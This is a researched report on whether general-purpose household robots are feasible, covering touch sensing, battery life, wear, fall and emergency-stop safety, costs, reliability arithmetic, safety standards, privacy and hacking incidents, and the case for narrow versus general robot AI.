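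Physical Intelligence's results on Holson's challenges are the best reply so far. Its robots have simple grippers and no force sensors. Holson chose several of the tasks because he believed they would need a sense of touch, and he now says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers can do. The robots infer force from camera images. A camera on the wrist shows the rubber fingertips deforming as they grip. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife pressing into the bread, and the policy learns from many demonstrations how far the bread should give.

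This is good evidence that a robot can do many delicate jobs without touch sensors, but it doesn't refute Brooks's claim about video. Physical Intelligence's policies learned these tasks from recordings of the robots themselves, which include the grippers' exact movements. The successes were also narrow. In the key demonstrations, the robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had trained on those locks. The method works only when the camera can see the point of contact, so it wouldn't help with the gym bag.

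Figure's Helix 2.5 result is more direct evidence about the value of human recordings. If the company's numbers are right, these recordings help a great deal, even though they don't capture everything a hand feels. But the robots also had task-specific data, and gathering toys, folding towels and making beds take less finger dexterity than turning a key.

Robot makers seem unwilling to rely on cameras alone. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, and Figure says the sensors in Figure 03's hands can detect a force of only three grams. Laboratory sensors can do more. Scientific American's *Meet Your Future Robot Servants, Caregivers and Explorers* describes a robot that rubs silk between two fingers and tells with over 98% accuracy whether it is holding one, two or three layers. Another sensor, GelSight, can read the tiny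 letters on the stud of a Lego brick. Holson objects to touch sensors on practical grounds, because they are more expensive and delicate than cameras, and much less mature.

### Batteries, wear and falls

Humanoids can work for only a few hours at a time. 1X's NEO has an 842-watt-hour battery and runs for about four hours, according to Mchunu's *1X NEO Review (2026)*. The motors, sensors and computer together therefore use an average of roughly 210 watts. An NVIDIA T5000 module at its full 130 watts would use more than 60% of that, so a humanoid this light has little power to spare for a larger on-board model. In Figure's parcel test, the robots took turns, each working for three to four hours before charging. Wheeled robots last longer, typically 10 to 20 hours, but they struggle on rough or sloping ground.

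A few hours of battery life is probably enough for a home, where the robot can charge between chores. NEO could run the dishwasher, fold a load of washing and tidy a room on one charge, even if it took several times as long as a person. Short battery life matters more in a factory, where covering a whole shift may take two robots.

Wear may be a more serious problem. Before Optimus goes to customers, Musk wants to make sure, among other things, that it doesn't wear out after a month of use. He and one of his engineers said the hand is the hardest part. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and unlike human skin they can't heal. The engineer also mentioned custom gears whose reliability is still in doubt.

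Wires are another weak point, because repeated bending at a joint eventually breaks them. Reflex, a Brooklyn company that makes a humanoid on a wheeled base, wants its wires to withstand at least 20 million bends. A joint that bent once a second for eight hours a day would reach that total in a little under two years. A household robot would bend most of its joints less often, but its owner might expect it to last as long as a washing machine.

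Robots' legs may be more advanced than their hands. Figure says that a Figure 03 walked 560 kilometres on a treadmill in nine days, taking 1.2 million steps. It drew its power through a cable, so the walk tested its joints but not its battery. A treadmill is also flat and free of household clutter.

A humanoid that falls in a home can hurt somebody. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, which is light for a humanoid, and is 168 centimetres tall. If its centre of mass is about halfway up, a fall releases more than 200 joules, about as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from four metres. NEO's soft body would absorb some of this, but a heavier machine with a hard shell would hit harder. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Goldberg says a fallen humanoid may thrash as it tries to get up, and he wouldn't want one near a child.

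Holson points out that a legged robot can hurt people while balancing, because it has to swing a leg forward very fast to stop itself from falling and may hit someone in the way. He prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head, which should stay upright if the power fails. This design would suit a flat with a lift, but it couldn't climb stairs, which is one of the main reasons to build a robot with legs. A manufacturer could therefore sell a safer, longer-running household robot sooner if it accepted that the robot couldn't reach part of the house.

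### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. The older skills feel effortless because the brain does the work unconsciously, so people easily underestimate how much computation these skills need.

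In 2026, GPT-6 Astra could choose the right mahjong tile but couldn't put it in place. Holson similarly says that language models could list the steps for making tea years ago, but that the hard part is picking up the teapot and filling it.

Robots can now do some of the physical tasks that Moravec expected to be hard for them. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in the summer of 2026, they competed in the high jump and table tennis, which need balance and quick movement. Yet no humanoid can be trusted to clean a kitchen. Jim Fan, who directs robotics at Nvidia, explains this with what he calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot can rehearse a jump many times in simulation, where each attempt takes only a little computer time, and then perform it well if nothing unexpected happens. If a kerb or a small child is in the way, the robot can't adapt and falls.

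Moving around also allows more error than handling things. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. This helps explain why delivery robots were already working on city streets when no robot could clean a whole kitchen. The paradox therefore describes what robot hands can do in 2026 fairly well, but it is a poor guide to movement in general. How easily a robot can practise a skill and how much error the task allows seem to predict progress better than how long the skill took to evolve.

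If this is right, robots find housework difficult largely because they lack suitable experience, and it should get easier as they collect more. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models of the time had trained on. Touch is likely to remain the hardest part, because simulation and video capture so little of it.

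## Could such a robot be sold at a price, reliability and level of safety that people accept?

More practice may make robots better at housework, but buyers must also be able to afford one and trust it not to hurt children or break dishes.

### What robots cost

Unitree's G1 costs about $13,500 but comes with few household skills. 1X asks $20,000 for NEO, or $499 a month to rent it. Merritt reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026) that renters have to commit to six months, so they pay at least $2,994. Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure 03 at $130,000 and that of Galaxea AI's R1 Lite, which has shown a limited ability to make beds, at $40,000.

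It isn't clear that prices are falling. The order page that Market Business News describes still offered NEO for $20,000 in autumn 2026, about a year after orders opened. At least one component, NVIDIA's T5000 computer module, has become more expensive and now costs $4,999, a quarter of the price of a NEO.

Mass production should eventually lower prices. In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, the International Federation of Robotics estimates that companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, compared with 34.2 million consumer robots. Manufacturers have therefore had little practice at building humanoids cheaply. 1X started production at a Californian factory in April 2026. According to SMARTmania, the factory can initially build up to 10,000 robots a year, and the company wants to build ten times as many by the end of 2027.

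In many industries, the cost of each unit falls by a roughly constant percentage whenever total production doubles. Raising total production from 10,000 robots to 100,000 takes about 3.3 doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, a robot that now costs $20,000 to make would then cost about $9,500 (20,000 × 0.8^3.3). The 20% is only an assumption. 1X's price also may not reflect its costs, since a young company can sell at a loss to win customers and collect data.

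1X says customers reserved its whole first year of production, 10,000 robots, within five days. But each customer paid only a refundable $200 deposit on a robot that would cost $20,000, so the reservations are better evidence of curiosity than of willingness to pay the full price.

### What a household robot has to save

Over five years, a $20,000 robot costs $10.96 a day before repairs. If its owner values an hour of housework at $15, the robot has to save 44 minutes of work every day to pay for itself. The table varies these assumptions, with illustrative figures for repair costs and the operator's pay.

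| Case | Cost per day | Housework it must save per day |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 robot, lasts five years, no repairs | $10.96 | 44 minutes |
| Same robot, lasts three years, no repairs | $18.26 | 73 minutes |
| Lasts five years, yearly repairs cost 10% of the price | $16.44 | 66 minutes |
| As above, plus half an hour a day of a remote operator at $20 an hour | $26.44 | 106 minutes |
| $10,000 robot, lasts five years, yearly repairs cost 10% of the price | $8.22 | 33 minutes |

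The three-year case matters because NEO's warranty lasts three years, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. An owner whose robot broke down soon after the warranty ended would have paid much more per day than one would expect from the headline price.

These minutes are the time a person would need. A robot working five times more slowly would take about three hours and 40 minutes to save 44 minutes, which is close to a full battery charge for NEO. With the remote operator included, it would need almost nine hours and more than two charges.

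Remote help may be the largest cost. 1X's operators are employees who work in the United States. If each hour of their time costs the company $20, 25 hours of help a month would use up a customer's $499 monthly fee, leaving nothing to pay for the robot. The business therefore depends on the software soon needing much less help.

Rivière and Denain make a more favourable comparison, with the price of a professional cleaner. In the United States a cleaner charges about $175 a visit on average, so a household that pays for weekly visits would recover $20,000 in a little over two years if the robot replaced the cleaner completely. A household that still needed someone to clean the bathroom would save far less, and one that does its own cleaning would save time but no money.

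### Robots on two shifts

A workplace can spread the price over more hours. Suppose a $130,000 robot works two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year, lasts five years and needs repairs worth 10% of its price each year. It would then cost $39,000 a year for 4,000 hours of work, or $9.75 an hour. If a worker costs the employer $25 an hour, the robot breaks even if it works at 39% of the worker's speed.

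In an hour-long demonstration that Rivière and Denain reviewed, a Figure humanoid sorted parcels at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. At that speed, the robot would cost $39 for the work a person does in an hour. The robots in Figure's later live stream averaged about one parcel every three seconds, so they may already be fast enough for this job. But if the employer needs a second robot to cover charging, the hourly cost doubles from $9.75 to $19.50, and the robots have to reach 78% of a worker's speed.

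Supervision also adds to the hourly cost of each robot, by $2.50 if one person paid $25 an hour watches ten robots and by $12.50 if that person can watch only two. A robot at NEO's price would cost $1.50 an hour under the same assumptions, so its supervisor could easily cost more than the robot. The International Federation of Robotics lists high training and maintenance costs among the obstacles to humanoids, and the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry.

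### How small errors add up

Most chores have several steps, and a mistake in any one of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a chore with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would finish about 60% of ten-step chores, and one that succeeds 99% of the time would finish about 90%. Figure's Helix 2.5 finished 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes, the same rate as a robot that succeeds at each of ten steps 94% of the time. To finish 99% of ten-step chores, a robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.9% of the time.

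Even a high success rate leaves many failures when a robot works all day. The next table assumes 50 separate tasks a day.

| Success per task | Average failures per day | Days without a failure | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | about 910 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | about 180 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | about 18 |

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that the best warehouse robots may reach 99.9% reliability. Rivière and Denain think a home robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could find a large market even at around $20,000. Some failures matter much more than others, so this view may be less optimistic than the table makes it seem.

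A robot that notices a failure can often try again. If each attempt at a step has an independent 95% chance of success, allowing two attempts raises the chance to 99.75%, and a ten-step chore then succeeds 97.5% of the time instead of 60%. Retrying works for a towel that slips out of the gripper but not for a dropped glass, and it helps little when the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first, such as a drawer handle the robot can't grasp.

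This is why slowness is less of a problem in a home than breakage. An owner who is at work loses nothing if the laundry takes three hours, but has to pay for a broken glass and sweep up the pieces. If one failure in five breaks something worth $20, a robot with a 95% success rate would break about one thing every two days. That would cost $10 a day, nearly doubling the cost of owning the robot. At a 99.9% success rate, breakages would cost 20 cents a day.

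NEO's touch-sensitive hands should reduce the damage, although Vargas cautions that good hands still need reliable autonomy. 1X's initial block on cooking also removes some chores where a mistake could cause a fire or a burn, but each blocked task makes the robot less general.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, switches cut the power to its motors and the arm comes to rest. Engineers can certify this kind of stop because it doesn't depend on the arm's software. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over. To stop safely, it has to keep its sensors, motors and balance software running while it comes to a standstill and for as long as it stays upright. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the "fail-passive gap".

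Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, studied the problem with a Unitree G1 that carried small cubes between two workstations. The robot worked in a partly enclosed area of 3 by 1.5 metres, and its safety system had three stages:

1. Detection: a person crosses a curtain of light beams on the open side, or presses an emergency button.
2. Evaluation: a safety-rated controller decides that the robot has to stop and sends it a wireless message. If the connection fails, the robot should also stop.
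3. Reaction: a program on the robot receives the message and tells the walking software to halt and keep its balance. The robot can't start again until somebody resets the system.

The equipment for detection and evaluation has known failure rates. In a Siemens reference system with similar equipment, the probability of a dangerous failure in these two stages together is about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or roughly one dangerous failure in 170 million hours. That system's reaction stage is a pair of switches that cut the power, so engineers can calculate its failure rate too.

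Nobody has a comparable figure for the G1's reaction stage. Its onboard computer isn't safety-rated, and how well the robot stops depends on its balance software and on what it is doing when the command arrives. It may, for example, have only one foot on the ground. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim that the complete system is certifiable. Siemens has a commercial interest here because it sells safety equipment, but its own researchers report where that equipment is insufficient.

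*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a partial solution. An emergency stop hands control to a fallback program that brings the robot into a stable posture. A neural network learns to recognise the states from which this program can succeed, so the robot can avoid the others. Ding and colleagues point out that such a monitor gives a probability, which is weaker than the guarantee a certifier would want.

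Homes don't have light curtains, the sensors that stop an industrial robot when someone crosses their beams, and people will often be within the robot's reach. A wheeled base would prevent most falls, but cutting the power could still be dangerous if the robot were holding a pan of hot oil.

Fixed arms are much further ahead. In February, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced safety certification for an industrial arm that works beside people without a fence and moves at up to 10 metres a second. The arm detects objects within its range and adjusts its speed. The company argues that safety, not intelligence, holds back AI robots. It sells safety technology, so it would benefit if customers agreed, but an outside testing company issued the certificate.

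### Safety standards for homes and factories

The main international standard for household robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its current edition dates from 2014. The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final draft by June 2026. A 2024 draft, which gives a good idea of the contents, requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their robot and reduce them to an acceptable level. It covers batteries, loss of power, collisions, instability while carrying a load, and autonomous decisions, and adds clauses on cybersecurity and data protection. For most hazards, it lists safe design measures first, then safeguards, instructions for users and ways to check the result. Its scope is mainly human safety, so a robot could presumably comply and still often break things in the home.

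ISO's safety standard for industrial robots that need power to stay balanced was still a committee draft in mid-2026. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. According to a project proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the existing rules for driverless trucks exclude balancing robots, and those for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around.

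More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the new ISO safety standard for humanoid robots and aim to publish it around May 2028, according to Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 (ZDNet Korea, *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*). She says standards aren't laws, but companies have little choice but to follow them once customers or regulators demand certificates.

Outside ISO, a study group of more than 60 people from the engineering association IEEE worked on humanoids for over a year. Its framework covers balance, falls and interaction with people, according to The Robot Report. The group's leader, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook balance and untrained users.

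Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision of ISO 13482 also misses something more basic, which is how robots and people react to each other. Someone might step back from an approaching robot and trip over the dog. Lee says the revision has no binding criteria or test methods for such hazards. The 2024 draft does include verification of autonomous decisions, so his criticism applies better to its treatment of interaction between robots and people than to the standard as a whole.

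Lee also asks whose behaviour a standard should treat as normal. Older people are among the main intended users of care robots, but the working groups don't systematically include them. A robot that passes its tests with healthy adults may misjudge someone who walks slowly or stops without warning.

### Certifying a robot that can attempt anything

A manufacturer with a fixed list of tasks can test a robot on each one. Suppose it wants to show that the robot makes a dangerous mistake less than once in ten years. At 50 tasks a day, ten years of work is 182,500 tasks. If the probability of a dangerous mistake is q per task, the chance of completing n tasks without one is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. With q at 1 in 182,500, the manufacturer needs about 550,000 tasks without a dangerous mistake to be 95% confident. One robot would take 30 years to complete them, but 1,000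 robots could finish in 11 days.

The result holds only for the tasks and homes in the test. A general-purpose robot has no complete list of tasks to test, so its owner may ask for something nobody tried. A software update can also change how the robot behaves, so the manufacturer may have to repeat some of the tests. The target itself may be too lenient for a mass product, because a million robots that each made one dangerous mistake in ten years would together make about 270 a day.

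Engineers could instead put a simple, certified safety system around the AI, which would limit the robot's speed and force whatever the AI commands. This protects people from hard collisions, but it can't detect when an otherwise ordinary movement is dangerous. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of a robot that can safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The two movements may need the same speed and force. To avoid the burn, the robot has to understand the scene, and it relies for that on the AI, the part of the system that is hardest to certify. Pappas and his colleagues recommend several defences, including clearer written rules for the AI.

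Restricting where and how the robot works would make it easier to test. Lee objects that this would also remove much of the reason to buy it, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home.

European law raises a similar difficulty. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. If a machine's behaviour can evolve through learning, its control system must keep it within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If such a system performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale. These rules suit a robot that sorts parcels in a marked area, but a general household robot's task is harder to define. The manufacturer could define it as housework, but would then have to assess the risks of all housework. It is less clear how far the rules apply to a model that stops learning before it leaves the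 factory. An annex to the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 relates the standard's requirements to the regulation, which may give manufacturers a clearer route to compliance.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets further requirements for AI that acts as a safety component in a product needing independent assessment. These requirements include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

The EU's new product liability rules cover products that go on sale after 8 December 2026, and they treat software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and the manufacturer remains liable for defects in the updates it supplies. A company that sells robots that learn new chores in customers' homes could therefore still be liable for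 problems that arise after the sale.

### Cameras and intruders

A household robot needs cameras to work, and its manufacturer wants the images for training. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 photographed the homes of testers who had consented to the data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures, and some of them shared images, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed groups on social media. The testers had not consented to this sharing, and iRobot and the labelling company said it broke their agreements.

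An operator can connect to 1X's NEO only after the owner has scheduled a session and let them in, and rings of light on the robot's head change colour while the operator is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. But blurring people still leaves other private things visible, such as letters on a table, and the robot can't clean rooms it isn't allowed to enter.

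Owners can also refuse to let 1X use their data for training, though the company's founder, Bernt Børnich, speaks of a kind of social contract in which early buyers provide data from their homes so that the robot can improve. The robot still sends some sensor data to 1X's servers when a task requires it, but 1X says it doesn't store this data. Customers can't see what happens on those servers, so they have to trust the company to keep its promises.

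Hacking is a separate risk. In May 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted abuse through the speakers. In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1, that let anyone nearby take full control. An infected robot could infect others within range.

A connected humanoid gives attackers more ways in than a robot that works offline. NEO's owner can control it from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset, so someone with a stolen password might be able to do the same. They might then be able to unlock the front door, as well as spy on the family or frighten it, as a hijacker can already do with a robot vacuum cleaner. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 includes protection against unauthorised use and control over who has access.

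## Would manufacturers use narrow AI instead?

A manufacturer that can't test its robot on every possible task could sell one that does only a few. Robot vacuums and lawn mowers already work this way, and Rivière and Denain put the combined market for them at $10 billion. Even if a general model could do almost any chore, a company might still prefer the narrow product.

### The argument for leaving generality out

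The case for narrow AI runs as follows:

1. A robot's job needs only certain skills.
2. A narrow system can provide those skills more cheaply and quickly than a general one, and it is easier to test.
3. Further generality adds risk without adding anything the buyer would pay for.
4. Manufacturers will therefore leave it out.

Industrial robots fit the first premise best. An arm made by the Japanese company FANUC may weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, and knowledge of unrelated objects, such as teapots, wouldn't improve the weld.

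In *When will we get the ChatGPT of robotics?*, the investor James Falkoff (2025) gives reasons to accept the second. Many robots have to be cheap, which rules out the processors that the most powerful models need, so he expects engineers to distil large models into smaller, more focused ones. He also stresses predictability, because a robot usually has to do a lot of work to pay for itself, and every stoppage reduces the amount it does. Micropsi Industries, a company he has invested in, therefore uses neural networks that always give the same output for the same input. Falkoff has money in companies that sell focused systems, but the costs he describes are real.

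The third premise is plausible for a hotel laundry. If a towel-folding robot could also use knives and open doors, its manufacturer would have more accidents to worry about, and the hotel would not benefit from the extra abilities.

The conclusion of this argument follows if manufacturers respond to cost, risk and demand in the ordinary way. But the argument assumes that the robot's job is fixed in advance. A laundry can describe its robot's job in a sentence, whereas a family that buys a household robot mostly can't.

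### Drexler's many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) defends a broader version of the narrow-AI view, covering very advanced AI in general. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected such AI to be a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Many people had instead pictured a single agent with a mind and goals of its own. Drexler thought the services could together eventually cover almost everything people want done. He called this "comprehensive AI services" and wrote in a section heading that agents with artificial general intelligence "offer no compelling value" beyond it.

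Drexler's reasoning is partly economic. People value an AI system for the tasks it performs, and different tasks need different abilities, so competition pushes developers towards systems that specialise. He also thought that broad abilities are best built by combining focused ones, and that separate services would be easier to check and control.

Applied to robots, this suggests a household machine with one component for folding, another for loading dishes and others for each remaining chore. But Drexler's position supports narrow robots less than it may seem to, because his services include the development of new services. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, equates automated service development with general intelligence. If an owner asked the robot to polish the silver and such a system built the missing skill in an hour, the robot would be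 general for all practical purposes, even though each of its skills was narrow.

Drexler also distinguishes what a system does from what it knows. A system that only translates may translate better if it knows a lot about the world. Similarly, a dishwasher-loading robot might benefit from knowing that crystal chips easily and that wooden spoons can warp. A manufacturer could want a broad model inside a robot that does one job, so a product's narrowness is weak evidence that the AI running it is narrow.

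### Narrow jobs that robots already do

The best commercial examples for the narrow-AI view come from warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items from storage and stows them in compartments. It handles items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area that people don't enter, and someone intervenes in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Rivière and Denain cite an estimated price of $300,000 to $500,000 for Stretch, several times that of a humanoid. So an expensive narrow machine can succeed if it is fast enough at a job that a company needs done all day.

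The American company DYNA Robotics is an even better example of demand for a single skill. It had a pair of robot arms fold napkins for 24 hours, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that they folded more than 700 with an accuracy above 99.4% and no human help. Rivière and Denain put the total above 850. On either count, the arms folded roughly one napkin every two minutes and spoiled about four or five. This was the company's own test, but DYNA's robots have since folded towels commercially, as described earlier. According to the German technology site heise, they work up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses.

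The software behind this narrow job, however, is a foundation model, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular uses. DYNA's co-founder York Yang says in RoboticsTomorrow (2025) that customers want speed and quality, as the narrow-AI view predicts. He adds that the company tried traditional machine learning but found that it adapted poorly to new surroundings and couldn't handle long tasks such as folding. DYNA's chief executive, Lindon Gao, says in The Robot Report that the robots now work in new places without additional data, and the company intends to develop general-purpose robots for businesses.

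DYNA sells its own model, so its account of the alternatives is not neutral. But it had strong commercial reasons to use a purpose-built system for napkins if one had worked. Its customers buy a narrow service, and the company found that a broader model provided it better.

### Changing the house to suit the machine

Some of the most successful household machines avoid the difficult parts of a chore. A dishwasher doesn't need to recognise a plate because it sprays everything inside. If builders and appliance makers could do the same for other chores, a general robot would have less work left to do.

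In *I Was Wrong*, the economist Robin Hanson recalls a bet he did not take in 1991. Josh Storrs Hall offered him $100 against $50 that by 2010 a robot would be able to clean an ordinary house, including vacuuming, dusting and scrubbing the bathroom fixtures. Hanson put the chance between one in five and four in five. He later regretted not betting against the robot, and guessed that it would be at least two more decades before robots did more than half of the house cleaning in most American homes. He weighted the cleaning by the time saved, so several narrow machines could meet his condition as well as a humanoid could.

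In a comment below the post, one of Hanson's readers argues that it is still easier to reduce housework by altering the house than by making robots smarter. The reader asks why washing machines don't count as robots, since carrying clothes to the machine is trivial work compared with washing them. The reader had a house with a laundry chute in the 1970s, and says a robot that carried a hamper downstairs would do the same job less efficiently.

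Owners of robot vacuums already adapt their homes a little to suit the machines. Hereid notes in Ohio State News that owners have to clear cables and small furniture off the floor because even the best vacuum can't move them. In cooking, the Thermomix, a machine that chops, stirs and heats in one bowl, can make dishes that Rivière and Denain have not seen any general-purpose robot attempt.

But a warehouse can spread the cost of altering a building over millions of items, while a single family has to bear the whole cost of altering its home. Tenants may not even be allowed to cut a hole in the floor for a laundry chute. Alterations also tend to leave the work that simple machines do worst, which is handling soft or irregular objects in unpredictable positions. Even with a chute and a washing machine, somebody still has to untangle the clothes, fold them and put them away.

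Household machines have probably already taken over the chores that were easiest to do inside a closed machine. Redesigned homes could remove more work, particularly in new buildings, but they seem more likely to shrink the market for general robots than to eliminate it.

### Rare tasks and the cost of adding one more

Housework contains a few common chores and a great many rare ones, such as getting a ball out of a gutter or changing the battery in a smoke alarm. As an illustration, suppose that a household has 1,000 different tasks and that their frequencies fall off in a regular way, so that the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The share of requests that the k most common tasks account for is then:

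share = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000)

The ten most common tasks would account for 39% of requests and the 100 most common for 69%. A manufacturer that built one narrow skill at a time would need another 900 skills to cover the remaining 31%. The true distribution may favor narrow robots more, especially if tasks are weighted by time, since laundry and dishes take far longer than checking smoke alarms. However, a household robot that couldn't carry out three requests in ten would annoy its owner.

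Common tasks also vary, because a home changes every week, while a factory can stay the same for years. Rivière and Denain observe that nobody would want to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet, or moving the furniture.

The advantages of narrow software also shrink as the list of skills grows. Twenty separate policies with 1 billion parameters each take up as much memory as one policy with 20 billion, unless the robot loads them from storage one at a time. Testing also gets harder, because any of 20 skills may follow any of the other 19, which makes 380 ordered pairs, and one skill can leave the room in a state that interferes with the next. For example, the laundry skill may leave the basket where it blocks the dishwasher door.

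The case for narrow AI also depends on the robot's body. A company that wants to sell towel folding can bolt two arms to a table, as DYNA does. Adding legs, a battery and a head makes little sense unless the robot will do many different jobs, so a manufacturer that sells a $20,000 humanoid has already committed to making it somewhat general-purpose. The narrow-AI argument is therefore strongest for cheap or stationary machines and weakest for humanoids, which are what most people have in mind when they ask this question.

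### Toyota's comparison of general and single-task policies

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is one of the most careful tests so far of whether broad training makes a robot better at a particular job. A team at the Toyota Research Institute trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then fine-tuned separate copies for individual tasks. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network from scratch on each of those individual tasks alone.

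The team made 1,800 attempts on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people running the real tests didn't know which policy was in control, and they used an overlay on the camera image to put the objects in the same starting positions for each policy. These precautions are rare in robotics. The team warns that many published results may be statistical noise because they are based on too few attempts.

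On 16 simulated tasks that were also in the broad training data, the fine-tuned policy did clearly better than the single-task one on three. When the team changed the lighting, colours, textures and camera positions, it did clearly better on ten. The single-task policy did clearly better on one task in each condition. One of these was turning a cup upside down, where the fine-tuned policy failed to move the robot from its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

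The broad training also helped with new tasks. The team tested real robots on five long jobs that the training had not included, such as fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel and coring and slicing an apple. The fine-tuned policy got significantly further than the single-task policy on four of them. The single-task policy never finished setting a breakfast table, and a copy of the broad policy fine-tuned on only 15% of the same demonstrations outperformed it. Overall, the team concludes that a policy with broad training needs three to five times less data for each task.

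That saving makes it possible to estimate when general training pays off. If the broad training takes G hours of recordings, a single-task policy needs s hours and a fine-tuned one needs f, the general approach uses less data once the number of tasks exceeds:

n = G ÷ (s − f)

The Toyota team collected about 545 hours of its own data and took the rest from public datasets. If a single-task policy needed 20 hours of data and a fine-tuned one needed five, the team would recover its 545 hours after 37 tasks. A company with one laundry product would never reach 37 tasks by itself. But if ten companies split the data collection, each would recover its share after four tasks, and a company that licensed an existing model wouldn't need to collect the 545 hours at all. Five hours is a plausible assumption, since Physical Intelligence says it collected less than nine hours of task-specific data for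 most of Benjie Holson's household challenges.

The comparison is less encouraging for selling a general policy off the shelf, because without fine-tuning the broad policy had no consistent advantage over the single-task ones. On the real robots, it was statistically indistinguishable from them in five of eight comparisons and worse in three. The team thinks the small language component made the policy hard to direct, and it found a coding error in how the training data was prepared that may have contributed. It also reports promising early signs from larger VLAs. The team trained each policy only once, so some of the differences between policies may come from luck in training.

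The best policy in these tests was thus a general model later specialized for one task. This undermines the claim that building a narrow system from scratch is cheaper, at least for a company that can obtain a general model, but it doesn't show that the company should sell the general version. The team also found that broad training mattered most when task-specific data was scarce, as it is for rare household tasks. A manufacturer with plenty of data for one job therefore has less to gain from starting with a general model.

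### What leading companies have chosen

Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a foundation model. The companies disagree on training: 1X derives movements from a model that generates video, Skild AI trains in simulation on many types of robot, and Generalist AI relies on a large collection of real robot data. All of them still fine-tune for particular tasks to get their best results.

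Something similar happened in software, where developers trained a separate model for each language task until adapting a large pretrained model gave better results. Falkoff says that general-purpose models have since put small single-purpose ones "on a fast track to obsolescence" because nobody has to pay for bespoke training. He doesn't expect this to happen in robotics soon, and thinks that general and classical methods will coexist for some time.

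The agreement among robot companies is meaningful evidence because they have different products and investors. But it concerns tasks that robots can't yet do reliably enough for wide commercial use. The tasks robots already do commercially are mostly simpler, and purpose-built systems do them well. It is too early to conclude from the choices of research-stage companies that narrow software will soon disappear from warehouses.

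### Robots that have to ask for help

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, expects agents to outcompete tools in the market. A tool only gives people information to act on, as a map application suggests a route, while an agent takes the action itself. He expects agents to win because people want the result, such as arriving at their destination, more than information about how to get it.

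Part of Branwen's case rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. The person therefore holds the process back more as the machine improves. Branwen also argues that a system that can act will learn more because it can choose which data to gather. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may delay such systems, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will persist.

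Branwen's argument is about autonomy, which is different from breadth. A robot vacuum, for example, is both narrow and autonomous. The argument therefore doesn't count directly against narrow AI, although people sometimes use it that way.

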